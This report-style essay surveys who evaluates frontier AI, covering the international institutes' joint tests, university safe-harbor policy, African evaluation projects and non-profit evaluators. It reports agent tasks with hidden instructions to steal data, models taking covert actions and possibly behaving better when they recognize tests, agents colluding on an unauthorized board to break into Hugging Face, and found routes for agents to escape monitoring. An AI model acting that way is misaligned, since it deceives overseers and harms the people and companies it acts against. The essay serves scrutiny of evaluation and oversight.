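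Supporters of the move think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The export controls on Mythos and Fable support this view, because the center was formally separate from the White House at the time and its evaluations seem to have had little influence.

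Statements by the two men in charge give some support to each reading. Kratsios told Congress that the center needs more resources, while Cairncross was among the officials who told it to stop publishing. The center could therefore gain influence inside the government while the public learns less about its findings.

Britain's experience suggests that an evaluator can be close to a head of government and still publish. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The White House could show that it wants the same for the center by letting it resume publishing reports and by appointing a permanent director. Neither seems to have happened by early December 2026.

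Congress may press the matter after the midterm elections, in which Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January they will be able to subpoena documents, which Khanna, as a member of the minority, could only request. If the current Congress does not pass H.R. 9363 before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill, and until it passes the center will have no law of its own to protect its budget or its work.

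## Joint tests by the international network of institutes

The British and American institutes belong to a group of ten public testing bodies. The others are from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The group formed in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members met in San Diego in early December 2025 and confirmed a new mandate and name, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain is its coordinator for 2026.

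Countries have several reasons to pool their testing. Developers release the same model around the world, and safeguards that work in English may fail in Korean. Few institutes employ native speakers of many languages, so most need partners to find such failures. Institutes also need to know whether a score from London is comparable to one from Singapore. Newer institutes hope to learn from more experienced ones. The Network has published three joint exercises, which have served some of these aims better than others.

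### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot and tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. All three ran two public benchmarks, one of school math problems and one of reading questions, some of which the text didn't answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) admitted that both were probably too easy to be very informative about a modern model. It chose them to find out what happens when several institutes run the same test.

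On the math problems, Singapore reported that the model got 89.9% correct, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, so the model made nearly three times as many mistakes in Singapore's test as in the American one. The institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's final answer and to limits on how much the model could write before answering. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

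The reading scores also varied, from 73.3% in Britain to 82.7% in the United States, but the difference did not come from an error. The American team had let the model reason step by step and had spent more time improving its instructions. Either approach can be reasonable, depending on whether the evaluator wants to measure the model's best or ordinary performance.

The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. However, the worked examples that showed it how to reason were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. The Network concluded that it should involve native speakers.

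### Ten languages in February 2025

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United Kingdom ran a cybersecurity strand. France supplied one of its internal benchmarks for that strand, and Japan and South Korea translated test material, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026).

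The larger published report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), covers the multilingual strand. It describes tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran them all on Moonshot, its open-source testing software. A third language model and people at the institutes both judged whether each response was acceptable, and the human verdict counted when they disagreed.

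On average, human annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. But both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

The automated judge's ratings differed from human annotators' most often in Japanese (18.9% of responses), followed by Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). They usually differed on responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, and the response explained what the test required and recommended legal advice. The judge rated this response factual and suitably cautious, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the user. Since results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English,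 errors this frequent could easily hide a real difference between languages or create a false one.

Canada, which analyzed the Cantonese responses, found that one prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyrighted work, although its copyright in Canada expired in 2016. A model that helped a Canadian user copy the poem would therefore do nothing illegal. Better translation would not solve this problem, so Canada urged the institutes to consider regional law and culture when choosing prompts, before translating them.

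### Agents in July 2025

The third exercise tested agents in two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a third leader, but the joint report does not. The United States did not take part, although the cybersecurity testers used software from its center.

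For the fraud and leakage strand, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report on two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller open one. Each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. The tasks came in three types:

- A user asks for something harmful, such as a fake identity. The agent should refuse.
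- A user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The agent should do the task and ignore the instruction.
- A harmless request is vague or carries a risk that the user has not noticed, such as posting a list of messages that includes a password. The agent should ask for clarification or leave out the password.

Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Some mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service used in Kenya, and Singapore replaced it with Airtel Money in the Hindi version.

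The large model passed 46% of tasks on average and the small one 23%, far below the rates in the second exercise. But these figures can be misleading because they mix safety with competence. An agent also failed if it couldn't complete a harmless task. Canada found that when agents started a harmful task, they often finished it in English but only partly in Farsi, because they struggled with the translated tools. Canada expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

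With only 156 tasks, each attempted once per model in each language, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Comparing results on the same task in two languages is more informative. South Korea did this and found 59 cases in which an agent passed in only one of English and Korean. In 50 of them, it passed in English.

Two language models served as judges, and both were less reliable than the judge in the second exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. But in Mandarin they were stricter than the annotators.

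For the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two other open models on 119 hacking challenges, changing one setting at a time. Most changes had little effect, and doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might benefit from a higher limit, and McFadyen and colleagues later found large gains from higher limits, especially for newer models.

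Faults in the tests are probably the more lasting lesson. A keyword search found signs of trouble in the test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One task gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. The models could have worked around many of these faults, but the published success rates may still be too low.

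### Who designs the tests and who runs the models

Adan and colleagues studied how the members had divided this work and distinguished two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what an evaluation tests and how. It includes setting the framework, such as what counts as harm and how to score a response, and supplying content, such as tasks or translations, for someone else's framework. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the evaluation depends on.

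An institute that writes excellent tasks but cannot run them depends on a partner to learn the results. One that only runs tests designed by others gains practical experience but cannot decide which dangers matter in its own country. Adan and colleagues argue that an independent evaluator needs to be able to design and run tests, along with the freedom to publish and the means to continue after a project ends.

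They coded the role of every participating member in each exercise, which produced ten records for each of the first two exercises and nine for the third, 29 in all. The table gives the totals. "New material" includes tasks, tools, benchmarks, scoring methods and variations on the main test.

| Member | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises it led or gave new material |
|---|---|---|---|
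| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya, the only African member, moved from annotating and analyzing Kiswahili responses in the second exercise to writing tasks and tools in the third. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring framework, and the reports do not show Kenya running a model in any exercise. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise without leading it, and Kenya was the only one of them that did not run models.

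A shortage of money cannot fully explain this pattern, because Canada, a rich country, has no recorded model runs either. But the coding may slightly understate Canada's part. Its Farsi analysis describes an extra test in which Granite Guardian, a small model that screens prompts, flagged nearly all of the prompts as harmful, so Canada seems to have run at least one model, although not one of the agents under test.

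Adan and colleagues acknowledge that published records cannot show whether an institute chose its role or had to accept it. Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have agreed to specialize in languages. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so some members may have had roles that went unreported. Seven of the 29 records are blank because the pilot report names only that exercise's three leaders. For most members, the study compares just two exercises, held five months apart.

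Adan and colleagues also observe that automated scoring in the third exercise worked worst for the languages of participants with the least control over it, though they do not claim a causal link. The second exercise gives little support for one. The automated judge did worst in Japanese, even though Japan helped lead that exercise, and it disagreed with people at most 5% of the time in Kiswahili. In the third exercise, Singapore itself analyzed the Hindi responses, which were among the hardest for the judges. Differences in the models and tasks may explain the results better than the division of authority does.

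### Building capacity or lending it

The exercises have built some members' capacity. France, South Korea and the EU AI Office have no recorded model runs in the second exercise, but all three ran tests in the third. France tried a different model and a new set of instructions for the judge, and South Korea tested models of different sizes. Kenya gained experience writing tests, which is also a scarce skill.

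For Kenya, however, the arrangement still looks more like borrowing capacity than building its own. The pilot's most useful lessons came from institutes running the same test separately and finding out why their scores differed. An institute that receives finished transcripts has less chance to learn how a length limit or faulty software can change a result. Adan and colleagues found no public record that Kenya has its own computing power for evaluations or a right to rerun the tests it helped to write.

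Central control makes the results easier to compare, because Singapore runs the tests in every language with the same settings, and it lets the other institutes spend their time on translation and annotation. But one mistake in Singapore would affect all the languages at once. Australia and Japan guarded against this in the second exercise by running their own tests in Mandarin and Japanese. If Kenya did the same in Kiswahili, it would gain practice and give the Network another check.

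Adan and colleagues recommend that each member lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and receive direct access to models and computing power. They also want members to be free to publish separately and keep using the datasets and tools they helped to build. Some of this would be cheap, because the prompts from the second exercise are already public and anyone can download the two models that Singapore tested. Kenya would mainly need computing power and staff time to repeat that test. But it would still lack access to unreleased models, which the published exercises do not appear to have covered.

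The Network presents its exercises more as work on methods than as training for weaker members. It described the pilot as a way to explore methods, and the report on agents puts methods ahead of results. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's purpose is to build internationally recognized ways to measure advanced AI. The British science department, DSIT, comes closer to the goal of building capacity by promising to help partners develop rigorous tests. Members also have national aims. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the American center would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement.

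Since the San Diego meeting, the Network has concentrated on written guidance. Its members agreed that evaluators should state their objectives in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. They did not settle how much detail to publish about dangerous abilities, or how to test a complete AI product rather than the model inside it.

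In July 2026, the institutes presented their first guidance document at a meeting in Seoul. *Best Practice* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated evaluation of language models. It builds on American guidance, and AISI writes that it is meant for the growing number of outside evaluators. Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on one of the open questions. Canada argued that evaluators should share as much as they can and withhold only sensitive details, such as test questions about weapons.

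The Network plans to write guidance on agents next. Guidance can reach far more evaluators than a joint exercise, but it gives them no practice in running tests. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025, so Kenya and Canada have not had another published exercise in which to take on a larger role.

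## University researchers as evaluators

University researchers, like Kenya's institute, can often write good tests but don't own the models and computers they need to run them. Most academics also use frontier models as ordinary customers, under terms of service that may forbid the tests they want to run.

### What universities supply and what they lack

Much academic work on evaluation needs no secret information. In 2025, for example, researchers from Georgia Tech and Google Research designed a test of cultural bias in medical language models. They built it around herbal remedies from ten African countries, which they found in published papers and World Health Organization guidelines. The same year, researchers at South African universities described SAfriSenti, a public collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five Southern African languages, for testing how well a model recognizes sentiment.

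Academics also study measurement itself, including whether a test measures what people think it does. Adan and colleagues, most of whom work at Oxford and the University of the Witwatersrand, distinguish a test's technical rigor from how well it suits the place where people will use the model. AfroBench, a benchmark covering 64 African languages, shows why both matter. Its designers adapted many of the tasks from English, so a low score may reflect a poor adaptation rather than a weak model.

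Governments also draw on people trained at universities. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang of Stanford, who worked on the HELM benchmark, later helped prepare California's report on frontier AI.

Universities are much weaker in access and resources. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and found none that documented access to an unreleased model or to the internals of a proprietary one. They also cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power.

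### How terms of service deter testing

To find out whether a model will write hate speech, a tester has to ask it for hate speech. Developers' usage policies generally forbid such requests, and their terms of service let them close the account of anyone who makes one, or take legal action. The companies wrote these rules to stop attackers, but the rules also apply to researchers.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. They knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the case they describe, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his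 account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and blocks on payment cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. A researcher who loses an account may also have to stop unrelated work on the same model.

Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who uses its computers without authorization or beyond what it authorized. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows lawsuits against people who break the digital locks on copyrighted works, which can include software.

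The evidence for account bans is stronger than the evidence for lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues cite legal threats against security researchers and OpenAI's allegation that the New York Times "hacked" ChatGPT to build its copyright case. They do not cite any case of a developer suing an academic for testing a language model.

It is also hard to tell how much research the rules have prevented. Longpre et al. relied on their own experience and informal discussions with colleagues, and they acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone who was deterred from the start. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax and list dozens of published studies that found ways around models' safeguards, so the rules clearly did not stop this research altogether. The rules may have had more effect on who did the research and what they studied. According to Longpre et al., some researchers chose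 milder attacks than they would have liked or shared findings only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without an account.

### The safe harbor proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues published an open letter asking AI companies to provide legal and technical protections for good-faith research. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reported more than 100 expert signatories in the first days, and the total later passed 350. The accompanying paper explains how the two protections, which it calls safe harbors, would work.

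Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their tests as authorized under the computer-misuse law, make no DMCA claims and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

In return, researchers would test only the systems covered by the policy, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would have to immediately stop any test that exposed personal data. Unlike Meta and Anthropic under their policies at the time, the company could not be the sole judge of whether researchers had acted in good faith.

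A promise not to sue would not stop a company from closing an account, so the technical safe harbor deals with suspensions. Longpre and colleagues offer two versions:

- Universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance. Each body receives its own access keys and takes responsibility for any misuse of them.
- The company keeps control of access but gives reasons for a suspension, hears appeals under a transparent process and restores the accounts of good-faith researchers.

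Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data, so advance approval has a precedent. But if companies chose only a few partners, advance approval would favor people at well-connected institutions.

One objection is that attackers could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on a person's conduct, which a court could examine afterwards, so malicious use would remain as risky for attackers as before. This answer works well for lawsuits but less well for account bans, because a company has to decide within minutes or hours whether to block someone asking for help with a weapon. A later appeal cannot undo a dangerous answer from the model. Advance approval therefore seems better for the most dangerous subjects, while appeals may be enough for tests of bias or copying.

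The proposal also cannot protect researchers from criminal prosecution, because companies can waive only their own right to sue. Producing certain images is a crime in some places even when done to test a safeguard, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, create safe harbors of their own.

### Company policies and the law in 2026

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the paper by extending its existing safe harbor for security research to cover "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a brief by some of the same researchers, still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. Many AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems.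 Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few gave the same encouragement to research on harmful behavior.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programs that reward people for reporting software flaws, introduced an industry-standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action and to support researchers if third parties pursue claims over authorized work. But adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own programs. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network and commissions their work, which for some takes only five to ten hours a year.

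Anthropic's disclosure policy shows why rules written for software flaws work badly for evaluation. Anthropic expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists, and to coordinate with the company before disclosing it. One successful attack may be enough to prove that a flaw exists, but an evaluator who wants to know how often a safeguard fails has to repeat the attack many times. Read literally, the policy gives these repeated attempts less protection than the first.

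American copyright law has become somewhat clearer. In 2024 the Copyright Office rejected a petition to exempt research into the trustworthiness of AI systems, including biased or sexually explicit output, from Section 1201 of the DMCA. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office, concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms, not from Section 1201. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said an exemption would therefore not solve those difficulties, and suggested that Congress or other agencies might want to act.

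The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed one aspect of the refusal, the office's confirmation that common research techniques do not violate Section 1201. Security Magazine cautioned that other techniques might. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) began its next round of exemptions in June 2026, but even a favorable result could not stop a developer from closing a researcher's account.

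Criminal law leaves a similar gap. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. Researchers who test whether a company's chatbot gives racist advice, for example, may have less clear protection than those who look for security flaws in its servers.

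Researchers have asked lawmakers to close these gaps. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointed out that Congress encourages protections for security research but not yet for research on AI safety. Bommasani and colleagues also endorsed safe harbors in their 2025 report for California, though this endorsement is not quite independent because Bommasani and Liang had co-written the original proposal.

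### The NIST consortium and government grants

Governments could give universities some of what companies withhold. The largest American attempt to bring the sectors together was the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST launched with more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations in February 2024. Members signed cooperative research agreements, which let a federal agency share staff, equipment and facilities with its partners but not pay them. The consortium could therefore let academics help write guidance, but it could not fund a testing team. Membership also did not entitle academics to test a developer's unreleased models.

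The consortium's agenda had begun to narrow before it started work. Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a research group, attended NIST's November 2023 workshop to plan the consortium. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, recalls that NIST proposed a working group on society and technology, which became one on safety and security. She had asked unsuccessfully for every group to address concerns such as discrimination in its work.

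The Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025 and made it industry's main point of contact. At the time, the consortium had more than 280 members, and it kept its stated mission of developing guidelines for AI measurement. Oduro doubted that cooperation with academics and civil society would keep working under an administration she saw as hostile to both. Her article is an opinion piece, and a change in priorities does not prove that the consortium's technical work suffered. But academic members of a voluntary forum have little power to resist such a change.

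NIST has supported university research more directly through joint centers. In 2023 NIST and the National Science Foundation backed a $20 million institute, led by the University of Maryland, that studies how to make AI trustworthy. In 2024 NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a center on testing and evaluating AI. Centers like these can develop methods and train students over several years, but their funding does not require developers to let them test models before release.

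UK AISI offers smaller grants to outside researchers. In October 2024 it opened the first round of its grants for systemic safety, which concerns AI's effects on the wider systems that society depends on, with £4 million in funding and up to £200,000 per project. Its larger Alignment Project, which supports research on keeping AI systems under human control, started in July 2025 with £15 million and offered up to £1 million per project. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among its backers. A university team can therefore win a government-led grant and still depend on a developer or cloud provider for part of its resources, which makes it difficult to keep public and company support separate.

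### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues examined how such dependence affects evaluators. They searched for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, assessed 47 candidates in detail and selected twelve that had enough public documentation. Not all of these were university projects. Two are Kenya's contributions to the International Network's joint exercises, and others come from companies, non-profits and Masakhane, an African research community.

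Three researchers coded each project separately and settled disagreements by discussion. As with the joint exercises, they recorded who controlled the design and infrastructure. They also rated how independent the African participants were.

| Project | Who designed it | Main resources | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya in the multilingual exercise | Mainly Singapore | Singapore's platform | None |
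| Kenya in the agent exercise | Partly Kenya | Singapore's platform | Minimal |
| Uhura (science questions and truthfulness) | African-led | OpenAI credits, companies' online services | Partial |
| AfroBench (64 languages) | African-led | Google and OpenAI credits | Partial |
| IrokoBench (17 languages) | African-led | Five short-term grants and credit programs | Partial |
| InkubaLM (small language model) | African-led | Microsoft credits | Partial |
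| Sunbird AI (speech recognition) | African-led | Hewlett Foundation grant | High |
| SAfriSenti (sentiment) | African-led | University computers, paid cloud services | High |
| Georgia Tech medical test | Outside Africa | Outside Africa | Not assessed |
| Barcelona ultrasound study | Outside Africa | Outside Africa | Not assessed |
| Critique of a medical benchmark | African-led | Public documents | Of the critique only |
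| Review of AI in African universities | African-led | Published studies | Of the analysis only |

Teams that designed their own tests but relied on company credits had at most partial independence. Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti, which had a foundation grant or their own hardware, were both in the high-independence category.

This link follows partly from the paper's definitions, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Their coding rules strengthen the link. They define partial independence as controlling design and publication while relying on infrastructure that a provider can withdraw, which almost exactly describes a team using company credits. They treat a foundation grant as the team's own resource while it lasts, although a foundation can also decline to renew it.

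The four teams with company credits all published their results, and Adan and colleagues do not report a provider cutting off a team for an unwelcome finding. Interference by companies is still plausible. None of the commercial programs in their study discloses its rules on what researchers may publish, and several of Uhura's co-authors worked for OpenAI, whose models Uhura tested.

The two highly independent teams also had an easier task in one respect, because neither needed a developer's permission to test a closed frontier model. Sunbird AI trained the speech models it evaluated, and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing language models. Uhura tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude through their developers' online services, and those developers could have closed the team's accounts even if a foundation grant had paid for the tests instead of credits. Money and hardware would make such a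 team more independent, but it would still need a safe harbor.

Some of the projects used very little computing power. Sunbird AI used about 20 hours on high-end processors for its study. The Barcelona team ran its model for reading fetal ultrasound scans on a single consumer-grade processor, yet the hospitals in five African countries that supplied scans had no documented part in the design or analysis. Adan and colleagues conclude that the hospitals lacked expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation, not hardware, so more computing credits alone would not have changed their role.

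### Can grants pay for repeated testing?

All twelve projects relied on time-limited resources. Company credit programs require researchers to reapply, and Amazon's research credits run in 12-month cycles. IrokoBench's team had to apply separately to five sources. None of the five benchmarking projects documents having secured computing power beyond the current project, although each new model makes the old results less useful.

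The computing bill for repeated tests can be modest. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000. At that price, testing 20 new models a year would cost about $40,000, which a research grant could cover. Staff cost more. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, a £200,000 grant pays two people for one year and leaves nothing for computing. The team must also replace tests that models have learned to solve, which can take months.

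Grants therefore work well for inventing a test but poorly for keeping it running. Funders usually reward new findings, and a tenth run of the same benchmark may produce none, even if governments need the result. When the grant ends, the people who know the test's faults may leave. Adan and colleagues recommend multi-year funding, dedicated computing power and renewable access to models. They note that Kenya's institute already has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate.

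AfroBench includes a smaller version that other groups can afford to run. For public models, a cheaper arrangement might be for a national institute to run a test like this on each new release while academics check the scoring and write new tasks. Testing unreleased models would still require an agreement with the developer, and few university groups have the staff to respond whenever a company offers a week of access.

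## Non-profit evaluators, from outside tests to desks inside the companies

METR and Apollo Research employ people who test frontier models full time, so they can respond more easily than most university groups when a developer offers a week of access. Both began with short tests of models nearly ready for release. By late 2026 both had agreements to work inside developers' offices, where they can study how a company trains a model and what the model does before release. The developers still choose whom to let in, and their agreements differ widely in what an evaluator can see and publish.

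### From finished models to company systems

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, and tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The team cautioned that it could not reliably judge the released model's dangerous abilities until it had tested the final version and done its own fine-tuning (further training). The team became a separate organization in December 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats METR's statement that its tests for OpenAI, Anthropic and others had been informal pilots and that it did not yet have formal agreements guaranteeing access.

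Testing before release has since become routine. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these tests covered long autonomous tasks, deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work. METR and Apollo both tested GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo looked for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared Sol with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions of Sol.

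METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only the developer's staff are using it. For instance, a developer may let a new model write code and run experiments on the company's systems well before releasing it.

Apollo ran into another limit during joint research with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the two organizations trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against scheming before acting. In tests, covert actions (deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task) fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Serious failures still occurred occasionally, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognized the tests. Records of a model's everyday work inside the company, which isn't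 set up as a test, would help evaluators determine how much of the improvement came from that recognition.

METR meanwhile began to check developers' own assessments. In October 2025, after reviewing an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR judged that the redactions in the public version were justified on balance and accurately marked. In March 2026, according to METR's list of its work, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities.

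METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and specifically rules out compensation for risk assessments. But it does accept model access and tokens from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Running a frontier model thousands of times would otherwise be expensive, and a company could withdraw this support. METR could now buy much of its own computing if it had to. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is roughly seven times the annual budget of the American government's testing center, although donors may pay the money out over several years.

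An evaluator can depend on a developer for more than money. In early 2026 METR tried out a common form of risk assessment with several companies, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* openly describes the compromises it made. METR offered a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company drop out without publicity. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and took care not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it also left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer rules on disclosure in future. The compromises were probably reasonable in exchange for companies' participation in a voluntary project, but readers could not have guessed them from the findings alone.

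### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine what had happened. They initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

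METR reported on August 26 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scoring software worked, rather than stealing the answers.

The three investigators could not read all 70,000 messages and files during their six days on site. Each of them would have had to read about eight a minute for eight hours a day. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they described as significantly worse than those of human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses often left out key details, were wrong or were overconfident.

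This weakness makes the finding about motive less certain than the numbers. Ordinary software can count messages, and a person can check the count. A conclusion about why hundreds of agents attacked a company depends on how someone interprets their reasoning, and Greenblatt acknowledged a lack of good methods for understanding the aims of AI agents that work together. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, dismisses the investigation as incomplete. The investigators' own account largely supports that description, but without them the public would have had only OpenAI's version.

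The same summer, METR and Redwood also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organization sent one researcher between July 21 and August 11. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and their company-issued devices never left the building. They found several new ways agents could escape monitoring or security restrictions.

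OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from that summary. Unlike in some earlier work, the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions independently. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

### The pledges of September 2026

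On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same at OpenAI and to give the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

Such promises leave room for an evaluator who is inside the building but not independent. On September 18, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for evaluators who were "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* gives the letter's minimum conditions for an evaluating organization:

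- Frontier AI companies do not own or govern it.
- It has no other significant commercial business with them.
- It accepts no payment or reward that depends on what it finds.

Under the letter, a developer may pay for an evaluation, but the payment must not depend on the result. The hope of a second contract can still influence an evaluator in a similar way.

OpenAI set out its own expectations four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document that uses two main terms. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that can be tested against evidence, and it includes the conditions under which the statement holds. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. OpenAI wanted assessors to judge whether the evidence supported its safety cases, whether its teams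 had kept to the conditions in those cases, and whether its training rewarded deception. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

At the end of the month, the White House made outside assessment a shared but voluntary commitment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord on super intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The pledge as described there is much weaker than Altman's, because a company could fulfil it by hiring one outside team to answer one narrow question.

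### Anthropic's terms

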